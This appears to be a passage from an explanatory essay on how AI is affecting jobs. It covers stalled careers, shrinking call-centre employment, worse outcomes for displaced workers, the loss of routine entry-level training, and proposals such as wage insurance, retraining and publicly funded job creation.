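Many careers stalled like that long before AI could be responsible. The Burning Glass Institute and New York University followed 1.3 million mid-career professionals over 25 years and found that 24.2 per cent had stalled, meaning that they had gone at least five years without a promotion or a meaningful rise, according to CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall*. With inflation at 3 per cent, a salary that does not change for five years loses about 14 per cent of its buying power. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT, so a stalled analyst in 2026 can't assume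 that AI is the reason. Any effect of AI would have to show up as an increase in a rate that was already high.

Pay in customer service hints at how existing staff could lose out even as the remaining work becomes more valuable. HR Dive, citing the pay-data firm Payscale's analysis of 10.2 million employees, reports that newly hired customer service agents in business services and consulting earn 42 per cent more than long-serving ones. Payscale's Ruth Thomas attributes the gap partly to a shortage of candidates and high turnover, and partly to AI, which takes over basic tasks and leaves call centres looking for people with more expertise.

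If Thomas is right, firms are paying more for difficult calls, but they are paying it to newcomers. An agent who has answered simple questions for ten years may be on the old salary, with no easy way to show they could handle difficult calls too. The explanation is Payscale's own, though, and the pattern doesn't hold in every industry. New recruits may also be doing a different job under the same title.

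### Where call-centre workers go

Call centres are a good place to look for people who moved, because their work was among the first that chatbots could do. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or declined while the others kept growing.

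Most people who leave call centres in those middle-income countries don't reach the better jobs. Of those who move, 10.8 per cent go into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get more out of a product) or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 per cent. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs much like their old ones, and most of them probably earn less.

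These figures leave out people who did not find another job. Revelio also builds its data largely from online professional profiles, which someone who goes to work in a kitchen or a shop may never update. The figures do not show that AI made things worse for the people who left, since call-centre agents may have made much the same moves ten years ago.

The forum post *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* suggests watching hiring in administration, sales and food service, where call-centre workers usually go next. Language models can do much of the work in the first two. Freund and Mann's model predicts this trap, in which displaced workers would most naturally turn to jobs that rely on the skills that have just lost value. A call-centre agent who moves to an office job may have to move again a few years later.

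Torsten Slok of Apollo is less worried. He argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the effects would appear first in the Philippines and India, which do much of the world's outsourced office work. According to Fortune, he points out that Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, and that unemployment has fallen in both countries since 2021.

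Slok's figures and Revelio's can both be right. Companies in rich countries may have closed their own call centres and sent some of the remaining work to Manila, which would raise employment there even as it fell worldwide. Slok's figures come from an industry association whose members also do other office work for foreign clients, and that work may have grown faster than call answering. Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happens to agents who change jobs, because an agent who takes a worse-paid job in a shop is not unemployed.

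In *Workforce in motion*, the consultancy McKinsey projects that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Growing occupations tend to pay more, but roughly 85 per cent of those jobs require a credential or certificate. Over 70 per cent of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid 40 per cent of the job market, mainly office support, sales and transport, so many of the people who most need to move can least afford to study first. These projections come from a firm that advises companies on such changes.

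### Out of work

In October 2026 Goldman Sachs published some of the first evidence on people who lost exposed jobs. Its economist Pierfrancesco Mei compared workers displaced from such jobs since 2025 with other displaced workers. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the workers from exposed jobs took about a month longer to find a new job and were about 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed a year later.

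Mei considers these effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology, which Goldman has studied using records of individual Americans going back to 1979. People who lost jobs to technology in those decades had slower real earnings growth than other displaced workers for years afterwards, and remained more likely to lose work again. According to Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026), shoemakers whose craft gave way to machine production in the nineteenth century could not move into comparable careers.

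For most people, lower pay probably costs more than the longer search. Someone on $60,000 a year who needs an extra month to find work loses $5,000. If the new job pays 10 per cent less for ten years, the loss is $60,000. Nobody can yet measure ten years of earnings for people displaced since 2025, so the comparison with earlier waves covers only the early, smaller part of their losses.

The new results also cover people who lost jobs exposed to AI, whether or not AI caused the loss. A software developer laid off in 2025 had trouble finding work partly because technology firms everywhere were hiring less. High interest rates and earlier overhiring would lengthen the search just as AI would. The cause makes little difference to the developer, but it matters to anyone using the figures as evidence that machines have made people replaceable.

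Payroll studies find that young people have lost out in exposed jobs while experienced workers have not. But among people who have been laid off, older workers do worse. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than other displaced workers, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work.

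A plausible explanation is that much of experienced workers' value is tied to one employer or occupation. A cook who knows a restaurant's recipes can ask for more money there, but those recipes are no use in the restaurant across the road. Mei's research on earlier waves of technological displacement fits this explanation. People who had spent less time in the job they lost recovered better, probably because more of their skills were useful elsewhere. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in real earnings over ten years as others displaced by technology. Someone can therefore be safe from replacement for decades and then find it very hard to get another job after being replaced.

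Older Americans have a harder time finding work after a layoff, according to official figures that cover all jobs, whether or not they are exposed to automation. Among people who had held their jobs for at least three years and lost them between 2023 and 2025, 72.9 per cent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026. The share was 57.3 per cent for those aged 55 to 64, and 38.6 per cent for those over 64, many of whom had presumably retired.

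Of the laid-off workers who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 per cent in the previous survey. The earlier survey covered layoffs from 2021 to 2023, when employers were short of staff and pay was rising unusually fast, so AI may not have caused the drop.

### Learning the job without the routine part

Beginners who cannot get a first job also lose the chance to learn from it. NPower (2026), an organisation that trains young adults and military veterans for technology jobs, lists the tasks that used to fill a first job in the field: helpdesk tickets, data entry, testing, basic coding and reconciling accounts. A junior who reconciles accounts for a year sees several hundred errors and learns which kinds matter. Employers could also see from this work that the person was reliable, which they can no longer judge very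 well from a cover letter. NPower reports that employers now want early-career applicants to have two or three years' experience, just as the jobs that used to provide it are disappearing.

In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, Patrick Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes the loss of routine entry-level work as a cut in a subsidy, because that work paid for training. A made-up example illustrates this.

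A firm hires a junior for $50,000 a year, and a senior colleague spends $15,000 worth of time each year teaching them. The junior's routine work is worth $60,000 a year, so the firm loses $5,000 a year. After two years the junior is competent and produces $10,000 a year more than they are paid. If the junior stays for three more years, the firm ends up $20,000 ahead.

Now software does most of the routine work, and the junior's work is worth only $20,000 a year for the first two years. The firm loses $45,000 a year, or $90,000 in total, and later recovers $30,000. To break even, it would have to cut the junior's pay to $20,000 a year during training, which few people could live on. Hiring someone another firm has trained is cheaper. But if every firm does that, nobody trains anyone, and after some years all of them are short of experienced staff.

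But if AI also speeds up learning and the same junior becomes competent in one year, the firm loses $45,000 and recovers $40,000 over the next four, so it nearly breaks even. In *The Expertise Upheaval*, Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues (2025) expect AI to shorten the time it takes to master some roles and, in others, to remove the junior tasks through which people used to build expertise.

Trials have not yet shown that workers learn much faster with AI. In a trial by Wiles and colleagues, consultants were no better at data science after using ChatGPT for it. In the patent trial, practice with the AI tool clearly helped only the experienced lawyers. Neither trial tested a tool designed to teach.

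Senior and junior software engineers describe the problem in the study *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). One senior had learned the trade as a part-time developer, taking on whatever small jobs came up. AI tools had since taken over those jobs at the same engineer's start-up, with no measurable loss of productivity. The juniors reported that using AI at university had made it harder to learn the skills that the seniors expected of them.

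The researchers conclude that the way juniors learned was already unplanned and unprotected, and that AI has made this weakness worse. This makes the loss easy for a firm to overlook. A start-up that gives its small jobs to software sees no drop in output that year, and it may be another five years before it needs the senior engineer it didn't train. By then AI may also be able to do the senior engineer's work, in which case the firm will have lost nothing. The people who never learned the job lose out whether or not that happens.

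### What might help, and whom

Wage insurance could help people who have to take a worse-paid job. The government pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one for a limited time. If someone goes from $50,000 a year to $40,000 and the scheme covers half the gap for two years, they receive $10,000 in total. The United States has offered roughly this to workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time without a job.

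That is encouraging for older office workers, who take longest to find work after a layoff. But the people in that study had lost their jobs to imports, and wage insurance helps only those who find another job. It also does nothing for graduates who were never hired, because they have no old wage to insure.

Training is the most popular proposal. RAISE US, one of the two organisations behind the missing-jobs estimate, aims to help workers train and change jobs, with money from two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). It started in June 2026, too recently to have results. On the Burning Glass Institute website, the subtitle of the missing-jobs report describes AI as opening new routes between jobs "for those who can reach them", which suggests that some workers may not benefit.

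Training only helps if there are jobs to fill afterwards. In New York, hiring for entry-level technology jobs has dropped steeply, and the Center for an Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC's Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that the drop has hurt people leaving training programmes as well as university graduates. A course also can't supply the two or three years' experience that employers ask for. Training is more likely to help where the obstacle is a certificate, as it is for most of the growing jobs in McKinsey's projection.

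Health care is one such field. Steele and Cruz averaged five sets of exposure estimates to help people choose a career, and found that jobs in health-care practice offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure. In most fields, better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed. The five sets of estimates also differ a good deal, so exposure scores are a rough guide for a student choosing a career.

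Firms could instead redesign the first job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines an outsourcing career that starts with answering calls, then moves to handling difficult calls, assessing quality, designing the AI's conversations and finally supervising the whole operation. Juniors would practise on the AI's output instead of on raw calls. But judging a machine's answer takes some of the knowledge that juniors used to gain by answering customers themselves. The study also leaves open whether firms will pay for such a redesign or just hire fewer juniors. Based on the calculation for the $50,000 junior, most firms would need a subsidy.

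In an essay that Irwin and Brown summarise, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues for keeping everyone in work instead of compensating people who have lost their jobs. He proposes that governments use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He writes that "tighter job markets give workers options".

Sperling's plan addresses the interchangeability argument more directly than the other proposals do. Two workers who can easily replace each other compete on pay only if there are too few jobs for both, and an employer who can't find anyone else has to pay more, however ordinary the work. The official layoff figures are consistent with this, since laid-off workers were much more likely to match their old pay when employers were short of staff. The plan would still leave many people in work they didn't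 train for. An analyst who became a carer would have a job, but the pay would depend largely on public budgets.
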